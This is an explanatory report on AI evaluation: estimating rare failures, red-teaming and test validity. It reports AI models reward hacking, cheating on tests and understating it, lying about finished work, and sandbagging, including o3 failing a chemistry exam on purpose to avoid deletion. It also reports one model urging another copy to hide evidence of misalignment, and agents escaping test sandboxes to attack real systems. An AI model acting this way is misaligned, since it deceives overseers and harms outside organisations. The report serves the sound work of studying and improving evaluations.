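Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to retrain the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In a game where a model has to protect a password, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 and also made the worst leaks far less likely. But the training needs a component that stops risks from rising. When they removed it and used one fixed division of the data, the forecast still became more accurate, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%.

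### Sampling from a less safe model

Another way to measure a rare failure is to make it common. In importance sampling, the tester draws answers from a less safe version of the model and then corrects for having done so. Write P(x) for the chance that the original model gives answer x, U(x) for the chance that the unsafe version gives it, and h(x) for the grade, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. With k answers from the unsafe version, the estimate of the original model's failure rate is

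(1/k) × the sum of h(x) × P(x)/U(x).

Suppose the unsafe version of the assistant makes an unapproved payment in 250 out of 500 attempts at the same invoice, and each of those 250 answers is 5,000 times less likely under the original model. The original model's estimated failure rate on that invoice is then 250 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would take about 10,000 attempts to produce one such failure.

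Angell and colleagues made unsafe versions of the models by adjusting their internal activations so that they refused less often. With these versions, they could estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and they generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. Their reference values came from 10,000 ordinary samples per query, which would contain only one failure on average at a rate of 1 in 10,000. The accuracy of their much lower estimates, some below one in a billion, is therefore unproven.

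Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested the approach at much lower rates, using events whose probabilities they could check independently, such as the appearance of particular words. They retrained the model itself to produce the event more often. For some events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, this method was over 800 times more efficient than direct sampling, even counting the training. On GPT-2 Small, estimates from 128 samples were usually within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. GPT-2 Small is tiny by today's standards, and a word appearing in a text is a much simpler event than an agent emptying an account.

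Importance sampling can give badly wrong estimates when the unsafe version fails in different ways from the original. Suppose that in 100,000 attempts, the original assistant sends money to the wrong account once and pays an invoice twice on nine occasions. The unsafe version sends money to the wrong account half the time but makes a double payment only once in a million attempts. Out of 2,000 tests with 500 samples each, about 1,999 will contain no double payment and will put the total failure rate near 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the true value. In the remaining test, the correction counts the one double payment 90 times, which raises the estimate to 18%. The estimates average to the true rate of 1 in 10,000, though none of them is close to it.

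Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage. They monitor how evenly the corrections are spread across the samples and hold back the training when a few samples start to dominate. This helps with failures that the unsafe version sometimes produces, but not with types of failure that never appear in the sample, because those don't affect the corrections.

Some researchers avoid the corrections by measuring failures where they are common and extrapolating to where they are rare. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) blended the word probabilities of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version that no longer tended to refuse. As they shifted the blend towards the original model, the logarithm of the failure rate fell in roughly a straight line. They extended that line to estimate the original model's failure rate.

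Their saving of up to 30 times was for predicting which harmful requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts, after it had refused each one 100 times out of 100. This task is slightly different from measuring a rate. A commenter on Pernice and Aranguri's article pointed out that extrapolation is also prone to under-coverage. In the commenter's example, a model insults users with two different words and the less safe version uses only one of them, so the method predicts one insult in a million answers when the real figure is 11 in a million.

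Reichherzer and colleagues apply a similar idea to a model before and after safety training. They calculate how the training changed the model's word probabilities, then reverse and exaggerate that change until the failure is common enough to measure. They also use the word probabilities of the sampled failures to calculate how fast the failure rate is changing, so they need only one batch of answers to extrapolate to the rare failure rate. In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of a separate direct measurement. Estimating rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 took roughly 1,000 graded answers, compared with hundreds of thousands for direct sampling.

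The reversed training did not always bring out every form of a failure. When the model wrote longer pieces of code, in which the same mistake can take several forms, importance sampling sometimes gave estimates far from the true rate. Extrapolation avoided these large errors.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, so they don't need an unsafe version. As the model writes, they repeatedly shift the computing budget towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in failure. They too need access to the model's internal workings. A developer has that access, as well as older and less safe versions of its models, but an outside tester who can only send queries and read the answers usually has neither.

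### Searching for failures deliberately

A red team finds failures faster than any of these methods, but it does not measure how often they occur. If an expert takes 71 hours to write an invoice that gets past the assistant's filter, the company learns that such an invoice exists but almost nothing about how many ordinary invoices would also get past it.

According to Jones and colleagues, a search can turn up failures so contrived that no user would ever cause them, and it can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place or stopping too soon. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, argues in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* that there are too many possible inputs for any search to give confidence that a system will never behave catastrophically. It would prefer to estimate the probability of such behaviour without having to find an example.

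In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, the centre's researchers Wu and Hilton (2024) compared the two approaches on small models. One method used searches for bad inputs to guide importance sampling, and the other extrapolated from the model's internal values without finding any bad input. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and the search-based method did best. However, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that the search often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs. The estimate then falls to zero, which a developer could easily mistake for evidence of safety.

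Whether to search for failures or estimate their rate depends on who will supply the inputs. The company needs to estimate how often the system fails on invoices from honest customers, and to search for failures that a thief would exploit.

### When the inputs change

All these estimates are based on the queries that the tester sampled or chose. Suppose one invoice in 10 million has a layout that makes the assistant pay the wrong account 10% of the time, and the assistant makes no other mistakes. Its failure rate is one in 100 million, far lower than 3 million failure-free trials could demonstrate. Then a popular accounting program adopts the layout, and it appears on one invoice in 100. The failure rate rises to one in 1,000, or about 300 wrong payments a day, although the assistant has not changed.

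A precise estimate for one wording of a request may be a poor guide to the same request with slightly different wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests, 25 times each, without trying to make them more persuasive. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%.

Angell and colleagues also used their estimates for 30% of the rewordings to forecast the worst results among the other 70%, with good accuracy. But they seem to have split the rewordings at random. If so, nearly every request in the second group also appeared in the first in different words, which made the test easier than forecasting results for new requests.

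Schwarzer and Niekum tried a larger change in the password game, making the forecast from only the mildest type of attack and checking it against the other types. The forecast's squared error more than quadrupled. They also prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough. A company therefore cannot rule out this problem by showing that its test invoices look like its customers' invoices on average.

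An adaptive attacker changes the distribution on purpose. In the faulty layout example, a supplier who discovers the layout can use it on every invoice, and his success rate is then 10% from the first attempt. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who do not learn from their results. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) also considers such attackers, who keep submitting random variations of the same request, and reports that their success over many attempts can be predicted accurately from a small number. This is useful for judging a persistent attacker only if he does not adapt.

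The company can at least watch for signs that a forecast no longer applies. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure the highest elicitation probability after release. If the assistant's developers forecast a worst case of 0.05 among 10,000 invoices but measure 0.4 on one of the first 2,000 from customers, the customers' invoices probably differ from those in the test. The company could then lower the payment limit while it finds out why, without waiting for a customer to lose money.

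## Checking that a result is valid and the test contained

Every score depends on someone deciding which runs count as successes. Suppose the office assistant's makers give it 100 unpaid invoices to pay and score it with a program that counts how many the ledger lists as paid. The program reports 100. A tester who reads the logs finds that the assistant paid 60 and marked the other 40 as paid in the ledger without paying them. The program counted correctly, but its count is not a valid measure of how well the assistant pays invoices.

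A test can also harm people who aren't involved in it. If the company's dummy bank turns out to be connected to a real one, the assistant will have made 60 real payments.

### Reward hacking

Editing the ledger is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the task or scorer instead of doing the task. It makes a system look more capable than it is. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model should complete half the time. The first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

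METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation looks for suspicious runs. METR runs each task six times. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag runs for review, and several people then examine them and decide whether to change the score.

This review was not enough to produce a usable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested in the same harness. Some of the model's submissions contained code meant to reveal a task's hidden tests, and in another task the model extracted source code that showed the expected answer. METR published three estimates that differ only in how it treated the cheating.

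| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The disagreement comes from how testers count the runs in which a model cheats. In a simpler case, a model succeeds honestly in 40 of 100 runs, cheats in 20 and fails in 40. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 50% (40 out of 80) if the tester leaves those runs out. With no chance to cheat, the model would probably have scored between 40% and 60%, depending on how many of the 20 it could have done honestly. The 50% figure is right only if the model would have succeeded in half of those 20 runs, as it did in the other 80. It is too high if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck.

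A time horizon magnifies such differences because success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. If a model's success rate drops by 10 points each time the task length doubles, a scoring rule that adds 20 points quadruples the horizon. METR also has few very long tasks, and it calls any reading above 16 hours unreliable. When it left out the cheating runs, several of its most informative long tasks had no data. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

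METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This judgement is reasonable, but METR's own test contributed little to it, and a trend is a poor way to detect a model that departs from it.

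Counting cheating as failure suits a customer who wants to know what a model can reliably do. It works less well for judging danger, because the model may have been able to do some of the tasks it cheated on honestly, in which case the score understates its ability. METR thinks that prompts and the wording of instructions can affect how much a model cheats, so a cheating rate from one test may not apply to another.

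Testers cannot rely on a model to report its own cheating. When AISI gave GPT-5.6 Sol machine-learning tasks with impossibly high target scores, the model often played down its cheating in messages to the user while calling it cheating in its private reasoning, according to OpenAI's system card. According to the GPT-5.5 system card, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Runs like these are useless for measuring programming skill, but they are good evidence of a model's propensity to cheat or lie, so testers should report them even when they exclude them from the score.

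### Refusals, contamination and broken tasks

The scoring rule determines how much refusals lower a capability score. OpenAI uses a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge and treats 80%, the experts' consensus score, as a warning level. GPT-5.4 scored 65% when refusals counted as wrong and 83.8% when they counted as right, so it exceeded the warning level only under the second rule.

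The gap implies that the model refused, or only partly answered, about 19% of the questions. If it had done as well on those as on the other 81%, it would have scored 65 ÷ 0.812, or almost exactly 80%. Counting every refusal as a success is the cautious choice for a dangerous skill, but the same rule has to apply to every model in a comparison. GPT-5.4's unadjusted 65% is 19 points below the adjusted 84.1% of GPT-5.6 Terra, a smaller model in the newer family, but the difference is only 0.3 points when both scores are adjusted.

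In a test of harmful behaviour, refusals bias the result the other way, making the assistant look safer. An assistant that refuses every task never makes an unapproved payment, but the test doesn't show whether it would make one if it attempted the tasks.

Contamination means that the tasks, their answers or close variants appeared in the training data, or that the model could find them during the test. This raises the score because the model can remember or look up an answer instead of working it out. OpenAI recommends private or newly written tasks and suggests checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. Very high scores from every model are another warning sign. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, says companies may be training on a benchmark if every model scores 95% on it.

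A tester can estimate the effect by writing new tasks of the same difficulty. Suppose a model gets 90% on 200 public questions and 70% on 50 new ones. With samples of that size, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 7 points, so a 20-point gap is probably real. The tester still has to show that the new questions are not harder, for instance by giving both sets to the same group of people.

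A broken task usually lowers the score. It may have a wrong answer key, a missing file or a requirement that isn't in the instructions. If 10 of 100 tasks are impossible, even a perfect model scores 90%. But some faults raise the score, such as a file of answers left where the model can read it. Developers should check tasks that no model or person has solved and tasks that a weak model solves surprisingly fast.

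Testers can also bias a result by checking it selectively. A developer disappointed by a low programming score will look through the failures and correct the broken tasks it finds, but leave undeserved successes alone. When the test measures a dangerous skill, the developer hopes for a low score, so it may correct the undeserved successes and leave broken tasks among the failures. Reviewing a random sample of both successes and failures avoids this bias.

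### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, makes a model look less capable than it is. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 model took a chemistry exam and found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out all the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a failing set. Apollo Research reports in *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* that GPT-5 also sandbagged, to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal.

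To test for sandbagging, Apollo gives a model a reason to do badly and checks whether its score falls. For GPT-5.5, the reason was that a high score might lead its developer to remove the skill or block the model's release. On one test, where it had an incentive to score below 50%, GPT-5.5 got 99.6% right. On two others, it got everything right with or without the incentive. Apollo said GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model it had evaluated that did not sandbag on any task in this group.

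Apollo also read the model's written reasoning. On the test with the 99.6% score, 52% of samples showed moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested. In some samples, the model called the test a "sandbagging/deception eval". Without the incentive, the figure was 0% rather than 52%, so the incentive had probably revealed the test.

These two findings support the conclusion that GPT-5.5 did not hide its knowledge in this test, under this incentive. The model's awareness does not invalidate that result, because only 0.4% of its answers were wrong. Even if all those errors came from the 48% of samples without clear signs of awareness, the model was right about 99% of the time in those samples.

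These results do not show that the model would answer honestly if it had the same incentive but no suspicion. Apollo could detect only the awareness that appeared in the written reasoning, and the model may have had unexpressed suspicions in the other 48%. A model disposed to hide its skills would also answer correctly if it recognised the test, so the correct answers in the 52% do not show whether this model was disposed to hide them. Awareness is not evidence of bad intentions either, since an honest model may also notice that a scenario looks artificial.

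The result slightly eases the worry that GPT-5.5's scores on dangerous skills are too low. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI's models have stopped sandbagging, because GPT-5.5 could also have improved on o3 and GPT-5 by getting better at recognizing the test.

GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy did not fall either when Apollo gave it an incentive to answer incorrectly. In one of Apollo's sandbagging assessments, however, the model was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. That makes it less likely that the model was behaving well just to pass, but Hsu and Arnesen's experiment suggests that a wrong guess can also distort behaviour.

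### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may hide its skills in a capability test or behave unusually well in a propensity test. It may also behave worse. OpenAI points out in the GPT-5.6 system card that a model may be careless because it thinks it is in a toy environment where nothing matters. This might help to explain the poor test results that Hsu and Arnesen found. Testers therefore cannot correct for awareness just by subtracting a few points from a model's score.

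OpenAI looks for a broader habit it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. Another model reads the reasoning and flags such passages. OpenAI found that metagaming was very rare in simulations based on real ChatGPT and programming traffic, but much more common in some artificial tests, especially impossible programming tasks. This is a good reason to build propensity tests from real use. When a model metagames, OpenAI suggests treating the test much like one whose questions the model saw in training.

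A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In AISI's tests, cited by O'Brien, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A tester who only read what the model wrote would have wrongly concluded that awareness was falling.

Apollo's results for GPT-5.6 Sol have the same ambiguity. The model expressed awareness in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warns that the newer model may be less aware or may only show it less. The GPT-5.5 system card reports 22.1% for that model, so these rates are comparable only within a single set of tests.

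Sometimes a model's awareness of being tested is strong enough that testers won't draw a conclusion. Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Scheming research*, a page summarising its work on each model. Ivanov, quoting the model's system card in a forum post, gives evaluation awareness as one of the reasons. Apollo Research (2026) explains that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to choose elicitation methods that minimise the risk of sandbagging, and to include a safety margin for the limits of their assessments. But nobody has a well-founded way to calculate how large a margin evaluation awareness requires.

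METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it, which suggests that OpenAI would also detect something worse. If later models misbehave much less, METR may become more worried, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. A monitor that catches open cheating may still miss a model that carefully conceals its behaviour, and OpenAI's incidents already included a model trying to tell another copy to hide evidence of misalignment. METR says that a traditional test before release cannot settle the question, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

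### Reading a test report

Readers of a test report usually cannot repeat the test, but they can check whether the report gives enough information to interpret the score. The third column below shows what the assistant's makers might write about trying to make it steal from the dummy account.

| Item | What to look for | The assistant's report |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The exact model version, harness, tools and safeguards | The release version with refusals removed, the customers' harness, and no payment limit |
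| Budget | Computing, time and attempts, and whether more would have helped | 100 attempts at $200 each; success was still rising at $800 |
| Transcripts reviewed | How many, who chose them, and whether they included the model's reasoning | All 12 apparent successes and 30 random failures, with reasoning, read by two people |
| Exclusions | Which runs the testers left out, and why | Four runs lost to a server fault, which the testers repeated |
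| Scoring rule | How the score treats refusals, cheating and partial success | Seven faked transfers count as failures, so the score is 5%; it would be 12% if they counted as successes |

The configuration matters because a developer may change a system after the test. AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, and OpenAI then updated them. But the version OpenAI provided for a further check had a configuration fault, so AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked. A reader who knew only about the test and the update might assume that AISI had confirmed that the update worked.

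Differences in access can also spoil a comparison. AISI could read GPT-5.6 Sol's full reasoning but not that of the older models it used as a baseline. If it found more suspicious reasoning in the new model, part of the increase could be due to having more reasoning to read.

### When the test itself escapes

To test extreme capabilities, developers often remove the refusals and filters that protect the public. They then rely on the test environment to prevent harm, so they are making a separate safety claim that nothing the system does in the test can affect anyone outside it. In the summer of 2026, this claim proved false for OpenAI, Anthropic and two outside testers.

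In July, OpenAI's agents escaped an evaluation that the company had meant to isolate and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had assumed its network restrictions would hold, but the software behind them had an unknown flaw. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the agents compromised four services in total. California has since sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general calls this one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

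Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs that summer and found three cases in which its models had reached real organisations' systems from third-party testers' environments. According to *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in SC Media, two of the organisations noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. In one case, a model published harmful software as part of an exercise, and the software ran on real machines. If each case was a single run, a random spot check of 1,000 transcripts would have had only about a 2% chance of including any of them.

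In August, OpenAI (2026) described two more incidents, both at outside testers. Irregular, a security company, told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access. It believed this was true, but it had set up the environment incorrectly. An invented target happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model attacked the site, believing it was part of the exercise. The model also found and used credentials for the site. Irregular was still auditing the incident when OpenAI published its account, but had found no effect beyond the site's own data.

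Evaluation awareness caused harm in this case. The model correctly recognized that it was in a test but misjudged what the test included. A model that treats everything it encounters as part of the test has no reason to be careful with a real website.

Irregular later said that the incidents its customers had made public all came from the same fault in one test scenario. This means there were fewer separate mistakes than disclosures, but also that one supplier's error can affect several developers at once.

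AISI's case was different because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. It had also turned off some safety filters. The agents' instructions listed the simulated networks they could attack and some systems that were off limits, but did not cover what they could do on the internet. AISI had in effect assumed that agents with a clear target would leave everything else alone.

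Models took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Some targeted real people and organisations. These attempts failed, and AISI says in its technical report, which Willison quotes, that it knows of no resulting real-world harm. But Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the actions were more severe than AISI had anticipated.

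AISI contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it, but the evaluation had started three days earlier. A short rehearsal might not have revealed the problem either. If each run had the same 10 in 122 chance of going wrong, the chance of seeing no problem in ten trial runs would have been over 40%.

### What the testers changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI then tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they run and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. By the start of October it had resumed most of its evaluation work. Irregular paused the affected tests, corrected the fault and added safeguards to the environment. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, handles requests for internet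 access and decides when a tester must stop.

*Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government published in November 2026, advises testers to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, give it only credentials they can revoke quickly, and test the emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards, and that warning would apply to AISI's test even if the instructions had been clearer.

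SC Media's commentary suggests recording the configuration each evaluation ran under. A tester who discovers a fault three months later can then work out which runs it affected and warn the right people. The record would also help readers judge whether those runs were valid.

Containment also has to begin well before the official tests. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), so tests of the finished model could not have caught it.

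Several experts told Alspach that the models with the strongest hacking skills may need a completely sealed environment. However, an agent that cannot download tools may do worse than a real attacker's agent would, and an artificial network may be easier to recognise as a test. Testers can restore some realism by copying useful tools and websites into the environment beforehand, but they should still report that the agent had no live internet access, since a real attacker would have it. Sealing may also fail. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that it is hard to build a box that can hold something much smarter than its builders.

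The assistant's makers can contain their tests more easily because their product lacks expert hacking skills. They can disconnect the dummy bank from every real one and give invented suppliers addresses that cannot belong to anyone. Before each test, they can run a harmless program inside the environment that tries to contact a server the company owns. If a message arrives, the environment is open and the test should not start. Passing this check rules out only the simplest mistakes, so someone still needs to watch the test and be able to stop it.

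## Why developers' evaluators become overconfident, and how to correct for it

The office assistant's evaluators have read the logs, repaired the filter and sealed off the dummy bank. Their manager asks how likely the assistant is to make an unapproved payment in its first month with customers, and the lead evaluator answers 1%. She could be right. But if she gives many different failures a 1% chance and 10% of them happen, she is overconfident, and a company that relies on her estimates faces ten times the risk it expects.

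### Measuring overconfidence

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time, the events she gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and so on. An overconfident forecaster's probabilities are too close to 0% or 100%. Her ranges can also be too narrow, as when ranges that should contain the true score 90% of the time miss it four times in ten instead of about one.

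One surprise is weak evidence that an evaluator is overconfident. If she gives each of 20 independent failures a 1% chance and her estimates are correct, at least one will still happen 18% of the time. Two or more will happen less than 2% of the time, so two would be a good reason to doubt her estimates.

Overconfidence is different from error, since even a well-calibrated forecaster is often wrong about single events. It is also different from dishonesty, such as reporting a risk as 1% while believing it is 10%. The company can punish lies, but threats and codes of conduct will not change an overconfident evaluator's estimate, because she believes it.

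### How evaluators become too sure

Evaluators know the launch date and who will be unhappy if it slips, so they feel pressure to report a good result even if nobody asks for one. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that companies design evaluations to confirm that a product is ready, and that competition shortens the time for adversarial testing. They do not measure how often this happens.

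Pressure can also influence which of the many reasonable ways to analyse a result an evaluator chooses. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how the harness affects safety scores, lists 29 dimensions on which an analysis can vary and found that the choice of scoring method could create an apparent safety effect or reverse it. An evaluator who tries three defensible methods and prefers the most reassuring one may not think she has done anything wrong.

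Writing a safety case encourages motivated reasoning, which means accepting welcome evidence more easily than unwelcome evidence, because the writers start from the conclusion that the system is safe and collect support for it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a fragment of a safety case about hacking that has seven parts, all of which must hold. To be 95% confident in the fragment, a developer would need 99.3% confidence in each part, because 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95.

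Suppose evaluators writing the assistant's safety case assign 99.3% confidence to each of seven claims when the evidence supports only 95%. They will report 95% confidence overall, but the right figure is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. Each exaggeration is only about four points, small enough for an honest evaluator to miss. This calculation assumes that the doubts are independent. A case that offers several separate arguments for the same conclusion might need less confidence in each.

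Colleagues who share assumptions can make matters worse by agreeing. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) describes 15 specialists in making websites more persuasive who predicted which of two page designs had done better with real visitors. Their majority vote was right in 24 of 50 cases, no better than tossing a coin, although they agreed strongly with one another. When n people's judgements have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

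n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent opinions. With ρ = 0.54, the 15 specialists were worth 1.8. If the assistant's five evaluators were equally alike, their five separate estimates of 1% would be worth about 1.6. Nobody has published the correlation for a real AI evaluation team, but people who designed the tests together probably share some blind spots.

Evaluators also write tests for the failures they have already imagined. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 learned to use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call this "calculator hacking" and say that their automated audit would have revealed it before release. They developed the audit later, so OpenAI discovered the behaviour through real use. Williams and Scurrell point to a similar gap in who does the testing.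 Red teams consist mostly of adults with technical jobs, and a message that a security researcher recognises as manipulation may look like friendly conversation to a child.

Finally, evaluators slide from "we found nothing" to "there is nothing". Suppose that before testing there was a 30% chance that the assistant had a serious fault, and that the test would find such a fault 60% of the time. After a clean result, the chance that the fault exists is

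(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 15%.

To justify an estimate of 1%, the lead evaluator would need a test that catches about 98% of such faults. Few evaluators know their test's detection rate, and the defences that failed under adaptive attack suggest it can be very low.

### The claim that self-evaluation cannot work

Williams and Scurrell conclude that self-evaluation by developers is "structurally incapable of ensuring safety". They blame commercial incentives, evaluators who think alike, and testing that stops at release. The point about incentives is specific to developers and hard to dismiss. But a developer could make its team's thinking more varied by hiring the psychologists and specialists in ageing whom Williams and Scurrell want on outside teams. Stopping tests at release is a weakness for outside evaluators too, and the developer has the logs it needs to keep monitoring the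 system after release.

Williams and Scurrell's evidence is a collection of incidents in which AI systems harmed people of all ages. The incidents show that dangerous faults reached the public, but not how many faults developers caught first or how many more an outside team would have caught. Williams and Scurrell leave that comparison to future research. They also point out that aviation, medicine and financial auditing all require outside checks, which is a respectable precedent but does not measure how much such checks would improve AI testing. "Ensuring" is also a very high standard, which no outside tester can meet at present either.

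Developers have better access, and Williams and colleagues measured part of that advantage. They forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave, once using recent private conversations and once using public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 1.75 with the private data and 2.44 with the public data. The researchers work at OpenAI, but they used the same method on both datasets, so it is hard to see how their loyalties would have produced the gap.

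Developers also disclose some of their own failures. OpenAI reported misbehaviour by its long-running model, and Anthropic reported break-ins by its models that two of the victims had not noticed. These disclosures are evidence that developers can find and admit serious faults despite their incentives. They are weaker evidence that developers find or admit most of them, because outsiders don't know how many faults developers missed or kept quiet about.

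The evidence therefore doesn't fully support the claim. Developers do find serious faults in their own systems. It is still reasonable to discount a developer's stated confidence in its own product, though nobody has shown by how much.

### Evidence from scored forecasts

The best evidence of overconfidence would be a record of what evaluators expected before their tests, scored against the results. We found no such study of developers' own evaluators, though one may exist. Without it, we can't say how overconfident they are, or even whether most of them are.

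OpenAI's forecasting study comes closest. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. The researchers finalised their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they looked at its real rates of misbehaviour.

Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with the assumption that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories but no better overall by the measure they had registered in advance. It did better where rates changed most, and was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. The worst forecast put calculator hacking at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, when the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most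 of that error to technical differences between the simulation and the real service.

This is good evidence about the simulation but only weak evidence about people. The forecasts came from a procedure rather than anyone's judgement, and they were single numbers without ranges, so they cannot be used to tell whether anyone was overconfident. They were also not strictly pre-release forecasts, because the researchers had updated their software after GPT-5.4 came out.

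Studies of AI researchers' predictions have found mixed accuracy. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), panels of five specialists judged which of two research ideas would work better, and their majority votes were right for 48.9% of 45 pairs. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), people correctly answered 73% of yes-or-no questions about AI-related advances. Neither figure shows whether people were overconfident, because both measure only accuracy, and a researcher who is right half the time is still perfectly calibrated if they expect to be right half the time.

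Medicine has better data on sponsorship, though evidence from another field applies less directly. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with other studies. The manufacturer-sponsored studies had favourable results about 27% more often and favourable conclusions about 34% more often. Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference.

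The most transferable lesson is that careful methods may not remove a sponsor's influence. A drug company can compare its treatment with a weak rival, and an AI developer can choose a small computing budget or an unskilled attacker, even if each then runs the test impeccably. The 27% figure does not carry over, because a developer testing for dangerous capabilities usually hopes to find nothing, and reducing effort is enough to make that result more likely, which is not true of a positive drug result. The review also measured results and conclusions, so it supports the idea that sponsors lean towards good news but doesn't show how confident their researchers were.

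### AI models as evaluators

There is much more direct evidence of overconfidence in AI models, which now do much of the evaluating. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. A fresh copy of each model then reviewed the finished work and estimated the chance that it was correct. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 77%, but only 22% of its solutions worked. The figures were 73% and 35% for GPT-5.2 Codex, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

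The models were usually wrong even when they agreed. When all three predicted success or failure before any work had started, they agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Newer models now exist, and judging a program is different from judging whether a system is dangerous. Still, a developer that uses a model as an evaluator should assume the model is overconfident until a test on cases with known answers shows otherwise.

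A model can be more lenient still when it reviews work it has just done. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the same actions both in a new conversation and as a follow-up to taking them. Models tended to rate an action as safer and more correct in the follow-up. In one test, reviewing code as a follow-up made a model five times more likely to approve code in which it had obeyed a planted malicious instruction.

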